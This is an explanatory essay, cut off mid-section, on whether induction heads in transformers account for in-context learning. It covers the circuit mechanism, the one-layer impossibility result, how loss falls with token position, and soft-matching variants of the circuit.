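# Do induction heads account for in-context learning in large transformers, and how can the claim be tested?

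## What induction heads do and what has been claimed for them

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of models with no more than two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, much the same team, argued that induction heads may account for most of what language models of every size gain from having more text to go on.

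The claim that induction heads account for in-context learning matters a good deal for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network performs. Researchers can describe step by step how an induction head works, so if the claim is right, a broad and useful ability of language models has a known and rather simple cause.

### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

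A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand. Lowering the loss by 0.4 nats means multiplying p by about 1.5. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

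Between input and output the model keeps one vector for each position, hundreds of numbers long in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The vector begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a plain sum:

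h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the encoding of the token, and each bracket holds what one layer's attention part and MLP part added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can measure how much one component raised or lowered a given logit.

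Each multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer applies the same nonlinear function at every position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but only attention moves information between positions, so any account of how a model uses its context has to include attention.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. One half of a head, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK (query-key) circuit, determines where the head attends. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. Positions whose keys match the query better receive a larger share of attention, and the shares sum to one. The other half, the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what the head writes. It averages the value vectors from these positions, weighted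 by their attention shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. In a one-layer model without MLPs, if one records the attention shares on a first run and holds them fixed on a second, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, which is a fairly strong justification for studying the two halves separately.

### The induction circuit

If a tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", a model reading "The Dursleys had a son. The Durs" has to predict "leys" next. General statistics about English are of little help.

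The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into the residual stream. At the first "leys", it therefore adds information about "urs". The vector at each position now contains information about both its own token and the token before it, in separate subspaces.

The induction head itself is in a later layer. At the second "urs", its query encodes the current token, "urs". The key at each earlier position comes from that position's label, so it encodes the preceding token. The query matches the key at the first "leys", whose label is "urs", so the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "urs". The identity of the attended token has almost no effect on this match, but it is all that matters for the next step, in which the OV circuit copies the token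 by raising its logit. This makes "leys" more likely as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues also give the matching step in symbols. If e(x) is the encoding of token x, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j contains a term of the form

e(x_i)ᵀ W e(x_{j−1})

where W is a matrix that yields large values when its two inputs are the same token. The shift from j to j−1 is what separates an induction head from a head that merely finds earlier copies of the current token. The paper's name for the arrangement is K-composition, since the output of one head enters another through its keys. The team checked the story against the weights of a trained two-layer model. A matrix that maps tokens onto themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads turned out to have strongly positive ones for the matching and the copying alike.

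Induction heads do not rely on which words tend to go together. When Elhage and colleagues fed their model a random string of tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the right places. When the current token has not appeared before, the heads attend to a marker at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing. Repeating an earlier pattern can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter" during the part of training when induction heads form.

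Models can build the same behaviour in other ways. Some induction heads match on more than one preceding token. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a position-based version in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position right after it. The 2022 paper defines an induction head by what it does, partly because weights are hard to read in models with MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). So when researchers report induction heads in a large model, they usually mean heads that pass this test. Researchers have fully traced the two-head circuit behind the behaviour in small models. Barez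 and colleagues still describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex, with the same core principle.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "leys" encodes only "leys" and its position, because there is no earlier layer to add information from other tokens. The attention score between two positions can therefore depend only on the tokens at those positions and on the positions themselves. An induction head needs the score to depend also on "urs", the token before "leys". Olsson and colleagues make this point in a footnote. It applies only to ordinary transformers, since they also built a variant that removes this limitation by mixing the preceding token's key into each key.

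One-layer models also use context, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Much of this is also copying. In the model they examined, 10 of 12 heads copied significantly, but each attended only to tokens that training had made plausible as continuations of the current one. Such a head can attend from the fragment "R" back to "Ralph" and promote "alph", but it cannot check what followed "R" the last time.

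The footnote rules out an induction head in one layer, but a single layer might still get the right answers another way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) address this possibility in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They define the task as outputting, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They prove that for a one-layer transformer to solve it, the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n. Theorists often use "induction head" for the
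 whole task, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for instance, applies the term to an entire transformer that performs it.

The proof uses a puzzle from communication theory. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds the number of the one bit he wants, and Alice may send Bob a single message. She does not know which bit he wants, so the message must be at least k bits long. To turn this into an induction task, Alice places her bits in a sequence and Bob puts a token before each one: a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct induction output is the bit Bob wants. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum over positions divided by another. In a one-layer model, each sum splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that depends only on Bob's, so Alice can send her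 parts and Bob can finish the calculation. If the heads were small, her message would be shorter than k bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer lets each of Alice's positions take in Bob's neighbouring token before the second layer computes its sums.

The theorem concerns only how large a one-layer model must become as the context grows. The one-layer models of the 2022 paper had 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. Twelve times 768 exceeds 8,192, so the bound alone does not rule out such a model solving the task at that length. Even so, these models never formed induction heads in training and never gained much from longer context, as one would expect from the simpler argument about keys.

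### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Induction heads are supposed to explain in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve because of what is in its context, while its weights stay the same. Researchers measure in-context learning in two quite different ways, and the 2022 claim is about only one of them.

The better-known usage of "in-context learning" goes back to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. It refers to few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model correctly completes a new case after seeing a few worked examples of the task in its prompt. The other usage, from work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in the same year, refers to how much lower the loss on ordinary text is at late positions than at early ones. Olsson and colleagues chose the latter because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, though they acknowledged that it isolates no particular behaviour. Their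 score compares the average loss at the 500th token of a context with that at the 50th. They call the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary, though a text's language and document type are usually clear by the 50th token, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token context.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) renamed this quantity the token-loss difference and reversed its sign. They subtracted the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50, so a higher number means more gain from context. In the 2022 paper's models with more than one layer, the difference settled at roughly 0.4 nats.

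How much the two measures can differ depends on the task. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, where it does not. Given "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", a model should answer "pen", which it can copy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it should answer "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, so a mechanism that repeats earlier tokens could produce most of the token-loss difference and still contribute little to abstractive few-shot tasks.

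The 2022 paper treats the two measures as loosely connected, since general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. Later readers often treated them as the same. Yin and Steinhardt cite the paper for what they describe as the prevailing view, that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot learning. In their own experiments on 12 models, however, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on a different group, the function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in models that gained layers during training or that run the same layers repeatedly. Once the experimenters removed enough heads, induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens, while losing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot performance. These results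 are evidence against induction heads being the key mechanism of few-shot learning, which Olsson and colleagues did not quite claim. They leave open whether induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference.

### The 2022 claim and its versions

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority" of in-context learning in large transformers, but they call their evidence for this preliminary and indirect. The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that large models contain circuits that use the same mechanism as the two-head circuit, or a similar one, and that complete patterns by matching similar items as well as identical ones. The second is that these circuits perform most in-context learning.

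The reference to resemblance is essential because it extends the claim beyond exact copying. In exact copying, [A][B] … [A] leads to [B]. In what the paper calls a fuzzy or nearest-neighbour version, [A\*][B\*] … [A] leads to [B], where A\* is merely similar to A and B\* to B; they might be the same words in two languages. This is somewhat plausible mechanically. The matrix W compares vectors, and in a deep model those vectors have passed through many layers before they reach a late head, so words with related meanings may well have similar vectors and count as a match. The paper supports the idea with a few heads from a model of 13 billion parameters, including one that follows a translation, but acknowledges that it cannot yet prove that induction heads do this in general. The extension also makes the claim harder to test, because similarity, unlike exact copying, has no sharp definition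 until someone specifies the space in which it is measured. If the notion of similarity is loose enough, almost any use of context would qualify.

People who say that induction heads "explain" in-context learning may mean that the heads produce some, most or all of the gain from context, which ranges from a near-truism to a very bold conjecture. Olsson and colleagues support "some" with an argument that needs hardly any experiment. A procedure that finds earlier instances and repeats what followed them will do better as instances accumulate, so a head that carries it out should lower the loss later in a text. This argument applies to models of any size but doesn't quantify the contribution. "Most" means more than half of the token-loss difference, which presupposes some way of dividing the credit among components that overlap and interact. "All" is stronger than anything Olsson and colleagues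 claim about large models. They come close to it only for small attention-only models (those without MLPs), where almost the whole gain appeared to come from induction heads. Later accounts have tended to drop these hedges. For example, Barez and colleagues, listing examples of circuits, write that two attention heads "cooperate to implement in-context learning", though elsewhere they confine the evidence from removing heads to attention-only models.

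Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the finished model. The phase change is a short period early in training when induction heads form and the token-loss difference rises sharply. Afterwards, the difference stays near 0.4 nats, but the loss at the 50th token keeps falling. Reducing the loss by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder from that lower starting point, and other mechanisms may have developed to produce the reduction.

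The paper grades its own evidence by kind of model and by strength of claim:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of the gain | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of the gain | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

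"Causal" here refers chiefly to experiments in which the team removed heads from trained models, which it did only in small models with one to six layers. In a model without MLPs, the gain from context is essentially the sum of the heads' contributions, so removing heads measures their effect fairly directly. In a model with MLPs, some of the gain may come from interactions between MLP and attention layers, so the grade for "most" drops to medium. For large models, which in this study had up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence for "most" is mainly that induction heads and the gain from context appear together. The original question concerns the bottom right-hand cell, which is the weakest in the table.

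Olsson and colleagues extrapolate from small models to large ones. Every model they trained with more than one layer went through a phase change and formed induction heads, the token-loss difference rose by about the same amount, and the models' predictions shifted along similar paths during training. They reason that if large models used a different mechanism, some measurement should show a change at the size where the mechanism switches, so the simplest explanation is that it stays the same. They grade this argument as only "analogy" and note that large models often behave quite unlike small ones. The measurements are also coarse. A single number such as the token-loss difference can stay the same while its causes change, a possibility they raise about the later part of training.

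Their most serious reservation is that other kinds of heads may contribute to the improvement. An induction head is one example of what a model can build once a head in one layer can use the output of a head in an earlier layer. Large models have many more heads and have room for combinations that small ones do not. If all such composed heads form in the same short period, then above some model size the others could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. Induction heads would still appear at the same point in training, and the loss curves would look the same as they do now.

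## Measuring how loss falls with token position

Before asking which mechanism lowers the loss later in a text, it helps to know how far any mechanism could lower it. The limit comes from the text's conditional entropy. This is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains for a predictor that knows the true statistics of the text and has seen the previous n tokens:

H_n = E[−ln P(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n)]

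H_n cannot rise as n grows, because a predictor can always ignore extra context. This holds only on average, since extra context can make a particular prediction worse. It also assumes that the statistics of the text are the same throughout, so that later tokens are not inherently harder to predict. An actual model's average loss is H_n plus an excess, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are the true ones.

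### Power laws in position

Entropy seems to fall with context in a fairly regular way. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the relation as

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where H_∞ is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context. They could not estimate H_n by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Instead they trained models from scratch on larger and larger portions of a dataset. Each model's loss after n tokens is an upper bound on H_n, and for small n the bounds converged as the training data grew. The fitted exponent was 0.325 ± 0.003 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, and 0.265 ± 0.016 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. With these exponents, every doubling of the context removes 17 to 20 per cent of the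 remaining gap above H_∞, and a tenfold increase removes about half. The team tested the law only over a few tens of tokens, so applying it between the 50th and the 500th token is an extrapolation.

The curve depends on the text and, within that range, hardly at all on the model. Cagnetta and colleagues obtained matching curves from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, Mamba (a recurrent network without attention), and infini-gram (a method that looks up matching strings in the training corpus). Because these systems use context in very different ways, the power law shows how much a good predictor can gain from more context but not which mechanism produces the gain.

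In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that the uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters. Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a transformer's loss falls as a power law in position across a context of 1,024 tokens. They left open whether language or the architecture and its training caused this. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured longer contexts with four models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens.

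Theories without copying can produce such curves. Scheibner and colleagues describe one in which every part of a text depends on a shared hidden variable, such as its topic, which a reader can estimate more precisely as the text goes on. They note that because the curve has no plateau, less than half a bit of uncertainty per character could remain once the variable is known. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow part of the decline to uncertainty about a hidden grammar. Its formula fits most measured curves very well, but for Qwen and Llama models the loss keeps falling at the longest contexts, where the theoretical curve is closer to levelling off. A smooth decline with position is therefore weak evidence for induction heads or any other particular mechanism, though these fits don't show that language models work as either theory describes.

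Some of the decline does not depend on word order. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much a model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) falls as it sees more of the preceding text, then subtracted the fall measured with the same words in scrambled order. Across ten corpora from six language families, the remaining gain per token declined with distance d roughly as 1/d, with a mean exponent of 1.04. If the exponent were exactly 1, the tokens 100 to 1,000 places back would contribute as much in total as those 10 to 100 places back. When the gain is measured as loss in nats instead of perplexity, the mean exponent is 1.18, so each tenfold step back contributes about two thirds as much as the previous one.

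The subtraction matters because raw perplexity fell with context even on artificial sequences with no sequential structure, apparently following a power law, while the order-specific part stayed near zero. Presumably, longer context gave the models more evidence about the kind of input. An induction head depends on which token followed which, so scrambling should remove most of its contribution, along with those of grammar and narrative. The order-specific gain is therefore a better target for the induction hypothesis than the whole decline, but it is still far from specific to induction.

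### From a curve to a single number

If L(i) is the curve of average loss by token position, the token-loss difference is

Δ = L(50) − L(500)

The slope of the curve gives a fuller description. Olsson and colleagues plotted the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of position, reasoning that a given percentage increase in context seems to be the natural unit. Integrating this slope over log position from 50 to 500 gives Δ. A difference of 0.4 nats over this tenfold increase in context averages about 0.12 nats per doubling.

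Unlike Δ, the slope shows where in the text a gain occurs. Before the phase change, the loss in the 2022 models largely stopped improving at around token 50, but after the phase change it kept improving well past that point. Positions 50 and 500 are therefore good choices for detecting the phase change, but comparing them leaves out everything a model gains from its first 50 tokens, which is a large part of how context improves prediction.

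Many papers instead plot perplexity over the whole context, which can mislead. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, point out that this perplexity is based on the average of all losses up to a given position. Suppose the loss falls to 2.5 nats by token 100 and then stays there. The running average still includes the high losses of the first 100 tokens, so it keeps falling towards 2.5 for thousands of tokens, and the model appears to benefit from distant context that it does not use.

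### The constant 0.4 nats

In the 2022 models, the drop in loss between an earlier and a later token grew from less than 0.15 nats before the phase change to 0.4 nats after it. The final drop hardly depended on model size, and a two-layer model gained about as much as one with 13 billion parameters. This is surprising because larger models do most things better, so one would expect them to make better use of a long context. Olsson and colleagues checked whether their choice of positions explained the result by comparing the last token of the context, number 8,192, with various earlier ones. The drop again varied little with model size, and by some of these definitions the small models gained slightly more.

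Large models predict better than small ones at every token position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, loss falls by about the same amount in both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models may need less information from the context because they know more about the world. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that larger models improve faster over the earliest tokens.

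Some of the puzzle disappears if one separates the text from the model. Write K(i) for the model's excess loss at position i, above the entropy of the text. Token 50 has 49 tokens before it and token 500 has 499, so

Δ = (H_49 − H_499) + (K(50) − K(500))

The first bracket depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model. The second is zero whenever a model's loss exceeds the ideal by the same amount at both positions, however large that amount is. If scale reduces this excess by about the same amount everywhere after the first ten tokens, Δ will be constant across sizes, even if large and small models use different mechanisms. But one-layer models never reached 0.4 nats, so reaching it evidently requires some ability that they lack.

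The same equation shows how the mechanism could change during training while Δ stays put, the possibility that Olsson and colleagues raised. Suppose that just after the phase change, copying supplies 0.35 of the 0.4 nats. As training continues, the model gets better at predicting names and phrases from general knowledge, which lowers the loss at token 50 and leaves copying with less to contribute, say 0.2 nats. If the model also learns to follow topic and style over longer stretches, and gains 0.2 nats from that, the total is unchanged. (These numbers are invented.)

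A model can get a higher score by predicting early tokens less well. If two models have the same loss at token 500, the one with the higher loss at token 50 has the larger difference. This matters in practice. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues compared gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters, although the models' results differed considerably below 100. A difference that started from such an early position would rank them by how poorly they predict at short range.

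The constant score also seems to conflict with other measurements of training. Kaplan and colleagues report that a model learns short-range information first and longer-range correlations later. Scheibner and colleagues saw the same in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose loss at short context soon came close to its final value while its loss at long context improved much more slowly. This pattern suggests that the difference in loss between early and late positions should keep growing. The results may be compatible, since the effect was small and the texts and positions differed from those in the 2022 study, but they are a reason not to treat 0.4 nats as a law.

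In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the losses of individual tokens while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training and then settled on a lower plateau. The average loss over all tokens followed a smooth power law because the drops happened at different times for different tokens. This result concerns training time, not position in the text, but averages can also hide differences between tokens there, so explaining Δ requires looking at which tokens the model predicts better.

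### Copyable positions

Induction heads suggest an obvious way to divide the tokens. Position t is copyable if some earlier position s, with 2 ≤ s < t, satisfies

x_{s−1} = x_{t−1} and x_s = x_t

A token is copyable if the pair it forms with the preceding token has already occurred in the same context. In the *Harry Potter* opening, the second "leys" is copyable, but the first "Potter" after "Mrs" is not.

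The definition uses the correct token, which the model does not know in advance. It therefore counts a position as copyable only if copying would have worked, and groups positions where copying does harm with the other non-copyable ones. The definition can overstate the role of copying because a pair such as "of the" is copyable almost everywhere in a long English text, though any model can predict "the" after "of" fairly well from general statistics. It can also understate that role because a translated word or a synonym does not count as copyable, even if a head found it by fuzzy copying.

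Let c_t be the share of texts in which position t is copyable. The average loss at t is then a weighted average of the two groups:

L_t = c_t L_t(copyable) + (1 − c_t) L_t(other)

This is an identity, and it holds for any model. But c_t itself changes with position. The more text there is, the more pairs have already occurred, so the copyable share tends to rise. Writing out L_50 − L_500 and rearranging gives three terms:

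Δ = c_500 [L_50(copyable) − L_500(copyable)]
 + (1 − c_500) [L_50(other) − L_500(other)]
 + (c_500 − c_50) [L_50(other) − L_50(copyable)]

The first two terms are improvements within each group, and the third comes only from the change in the mix. Suppose that copyable tokens have a loss of 1 nat and other tokens 4 nats at every position, and that the copyable share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The average loss falls by 0.39 nats, from 3.40 to 3.01, even though the loss within each group has not changed.

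This third term may partly reflect induction. Copyable tokens may have low loss because induction heads copy them, in which case a rising share of copyable tokens is how induction lowers loss in a longer text. But these tokens would have lower loss than others even in a model that could not copy, since the pairs that recur are often common ones like "of the". The split by itself cannot separate the two effects.

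A cleaner design keeps the target tokens fixed and varies only how much of the preceding text the model sees. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, describe an efficient way to do this for every context length up to a maximum, by sliding a window along the document. For the present question one could take targets near position 500 and predict each of them twice, from the last 49 tokens and from all 499. If one classifies the targets once, using the full context, the mix cannot change, and the difference reduces to

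Δ = c g(copyable) + (1 − c) g(other)

where g is the average gain in each group. If 30 per cent of targets are copyable and gain 1.2 nats on average, while the remaining 70 per cent gain 0.05, the total is 0.36 + 0.035 = 0.395 nats. Copyable positions then account for 91 per cent of the gain.

The 91 per cent is more like a ceiling on the share that induction heads could account for through exact copying, since copying from a matching token can directly promote the right answer only at copyable positions. Other mechanisms can lower the loss at the same positions. Once a text is recognisably about the Dursleys, for example, their name becomes more likely everywhere, with or without a head that matches "urs" to "urs". The small gain at the other positions is also a net figure, since wrong copying raises the loss there and may offset gains from other mechanisms. Separating targets whose pair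 recurs within the last 49 tokens would also help, since both predictions can then use copying and the longer context adds little. Experimenters can apply the same accounting to models trained without copying, or before and after they remove particular heads.

### Which tokens gain from distant text

The benefit of longer context is clearest for names. Cífka and Liutkus measured the loss of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by context length and part of speech, on eight English documents totalling about 20,000 tokens. For most parts of speech, the loss levelled off once the model had 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest class to predict from a short context, but their loss fell steadily, dropped below that of common nouns at 162 tokens and kept falling. Copying would produce this pattern, because a name is hard to predict until the text has introduced it. The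 exact crossing point is unreliable because it comes from only eight documents.

Their paper also gives an example of a gain that exact copying cannot explain. In a passage from a *Harry Potter* book, an owl swoops through a dining-room window, and a character later turns out to be mortally afraid of birds. The prediction of "birds" improved markedly when the context reached back far enough to include "owl" and "swoop". No earlier pair of tokens supplies the answer, so the model has to connect an owl with birds. It might do this through a fuzzy form of copying or through a much more general representation of what the passage is about.

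Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested far longer contexts on six books, using three models of 6 or 7 billion parameters. They repeatedly doubled the context, from 2,000 tokens up to 64,000, and compared the loss on each token before and after. Loss fell most on nouns and adjectives. It also usually fell more on the first token of a word than on the rest, which is plausible because the beginning of a word often makes the rest easy to predict. Loss on a token also tended to fall more when the added text contained further occurrences of the five-token sequence ending in that token, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.53. Repetition therefore predicts some of the benefit even at these distances, but it leaves much of the variation between tokens unexplained. A phrase that recurs in a chapter also usually fits the chapter's subject, so the correlations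 may partly reflect subject matter rather than repetition itself.

The average gain in this study was small because improvements on some tokens were mostly offset by worse predictions on others. When the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 53 to 55 per cent of tokens became easier to predict and about 45 per cent became harder. Over all five doublings, the average loss fell by about 0.1 nats, compared with roughly 0.12 nats for a single doubling between tokens 50 and 500 in the 2022 models. This comparison is rough because the texts and tokenizers differ.

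Hu and colleagues suspect that growing confidence explains part of the decline. As the context lengthened, the models concentrated their probability on fewer tokens, even when their top choice was wrong. When the top choice is right, more confidence lowers the loss, whatever the reason for it. Scheibner and colleagues found that with more context, the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 could predict a growing fraction of tokens almost perfectly, and the rest slightly better on the whole. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. Scheibner and colleagues did not check whether the near-certain tokens could have been copied from the context, so this result doesn't show that copying accounts for about half of the fall.

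### Choices that change the result

The first choice is which text to measure loss on. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on poetry eventually seemed to stop falling, whereas the loss on web pages and Wikipedia kept falling. They could not tell whether this was due to the genres themselves or to how well each was represented in the training data. The type of text also affects how much a model can predict by copying from earlier in the context. Program code and legal contracts presumably repeat themselves more than poems do, so a test on code would favour induction heads from the outset.

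Where the texts begin also matters. If every sample starts at the start of a document, position 50 is always near an opening, with its titles and introductions, so differences in loss between positions reflect both the value of context and the peculiarities of openings. Scheibner and colleagues deleted a random number of characters, up to 100, from the beginning of each text. The dataset that Lin and colleagues used shifts each sequence by a random amount, so that tokens at all positions are about equally hard given the same amount of context. The slope of the curve at position i measures the value of tokens roughly i places back only if this condition holds. Sliding a window, as Cífka and Liutkus do, has much the same effect. Document boundaries inside a sample are also a problem. Many training pipelines join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length, so the 500th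 token of a piece may be the 30th of a new document, and most of its context is then irrelevant.

Estimating Δ from single positions is noisy, because each text contributes only one token per position and token losses vary widely. If their standard deviation is 3 nats, 1,000 texts leave a standard error of about 0.13 nats on Δ, a third of Δ itself. Averaging over neighbouring positions reduces the noise but can bias the estimate near the start, where the curve is steep. A window covering positions 1 to 100 would raise the estimate at position 50 by about 0.05 nats even if loss were linear in log position, and the true curve is probably steeper than that over the first few tokens. Around position 500, a window of the same width adds almost no bias. A window of ten tokens on either side is a reasonable compromise for both positions.

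The context length used in training also changes the curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that even modest models trained on contexts of 8 tokens beat their largest models trained on 1,024 tokens at the earliest positions, because the models trained on short contexts could devote all their capacity to those positions. Two models with different training lengths may therefore differ in their early losses for reasons unrelated to how they use distant text. The evaluation length determines which differences are visible. Lin and colleagues trained transformers and several recurrent models, each with about 760 million parameters, on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling throughout, while the recurrent models' loss began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and was level after 10,000. A measurement that stops at token 500 would not show this difference, and a model without attention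 heads can also have a falling curve up to that point.

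## When copying becomes fuzzy: one mechanism or a family

In the *Harry Potter* passage, the mention of an owl makes "birds" easier to predict, an effect that exact copying cannot produce. The 2022 hypothesis covers such cases through fuzzy copying, in which either the matching or the copying may be approximate. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a benchmark for the induction circuit, notes that a match may require equality or only similarity, and that the model may have to copy the token after the match or compute a function of it. Since 2022, researchers have described several kinds of head that relax the matching, the copying or both, and have called most of them induction heads. How much the 2022 claim covers depends on whether all these heads use the same mechanism.

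### Soft matching as a weighted count

An attention head never picks out a single position. It exponentiates its scores to turn them into shares, so a position whose context matches only partly still gets a small share. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what an induction circuit computes as a result. In their construction, k heads in the first layer label each position with the k tokens before it. A head in the second layer compares the last k tokens of the text with the label at each earlier position s, and adds β to that position's score for every token that agrees. If m_s is the number of agreements, the probability of token v coming next is

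P(v) = Σ_{s: x_s = v} e^(β m_s) / Σ_s e^(β m_s)

This is a weighted count of the tokens that followed similar contexts. When β is very large and the full context has occurred before, only exact matches contribute. When β is zero, every earlier token counts equally and the prediction is the frequency of each token in the text so far.

Suppose a text ends in "grey cat", the head compares two words (k = 2), and there are ten earlier words it could copy. One of them, "slept", followed "grey cat". Three followed pairs that match "grey cat" in one position, as in "my cat slept", "black cat ran" and "grey dog ran". The other six followed pairs with no match, and one of them is also "ran". With e^β = 5, the weights are 25 for a full match, 5 for a partial match and 1 for no match. "Slept" gets 25 + 5 = 30, "ran" gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, and the total is 25 + 15 + 6 = 46, so the head gives "slept" a probability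 of 0.65 and "ran" 0.24. Exact matching would give "slept" a probability of 1, and an infinite loss if the next word were "ran". Soft matching would limit that loss to 1.43 nats. If "grey cat" had never occurred earlier, the total would be 21 and "ran" would be the most likely word, at 0.52, so the head falls back on partial matches without a separate rule.

If we group the same numbers by length of match, the prediction is a mixture, with 35 per cent of the weight on what followed the two-word match, 43 per cent on what followed one-word matches and 22 per cent on plain word frequency. Classical n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, used a similar method, called smoothing, because long matches are rare. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, for example, mixes match lengths in proportions fixed in advance, whereas the proportions in the induction circuit depend on the text, and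 long matches dominate when there are enough of them. The circuit also counts matches with a gap, such as "grey dog" for "grey cat", which the classical method ignores. A marker at the start of the text adds another kind of smoothing by drawing a fixed amount of attention and spreading the resulting probability evenly over the vocabulary, as if every word had occurred a few more times.

D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on sequences of five symbols, each sequence generated by its own random rule. An ordinary transformer with an MLP developed the predicted pattern, in which some heads copied the two preceding tokens and a later head spread its attention over full and partial matches. Models can also lengthen their matches as they train. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), the loss of small attention-only models dropped suddenly between long plateaus.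 The models relied on the frequencies of single tokens during the first plateau, then on pairs and finally on triples.

In these toy settings, similarity is just the number of identical tokens, so "kitten" still doesn't match "cat". But the formula works equally well if we replace the count with the learned comparison that real heads use. The circuit would then average over whatever followed similar contexts, with more weight on the more similar ones, much like the nearest-neighbour version that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Whether large models do this is an empirical question.

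### Three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues described three example heads from their 40-layer model and reported two scores for each: a prefix-matching score and a copying score, which reflects how strongly a head promotes the token it attends to. A literal copying head at layer 21 scored 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching. When the team gave the model the opening of *Harry Potter* with its first sentences repeated at the end, this head predicted names, the phrase "a small son" and eventually whole sentences.

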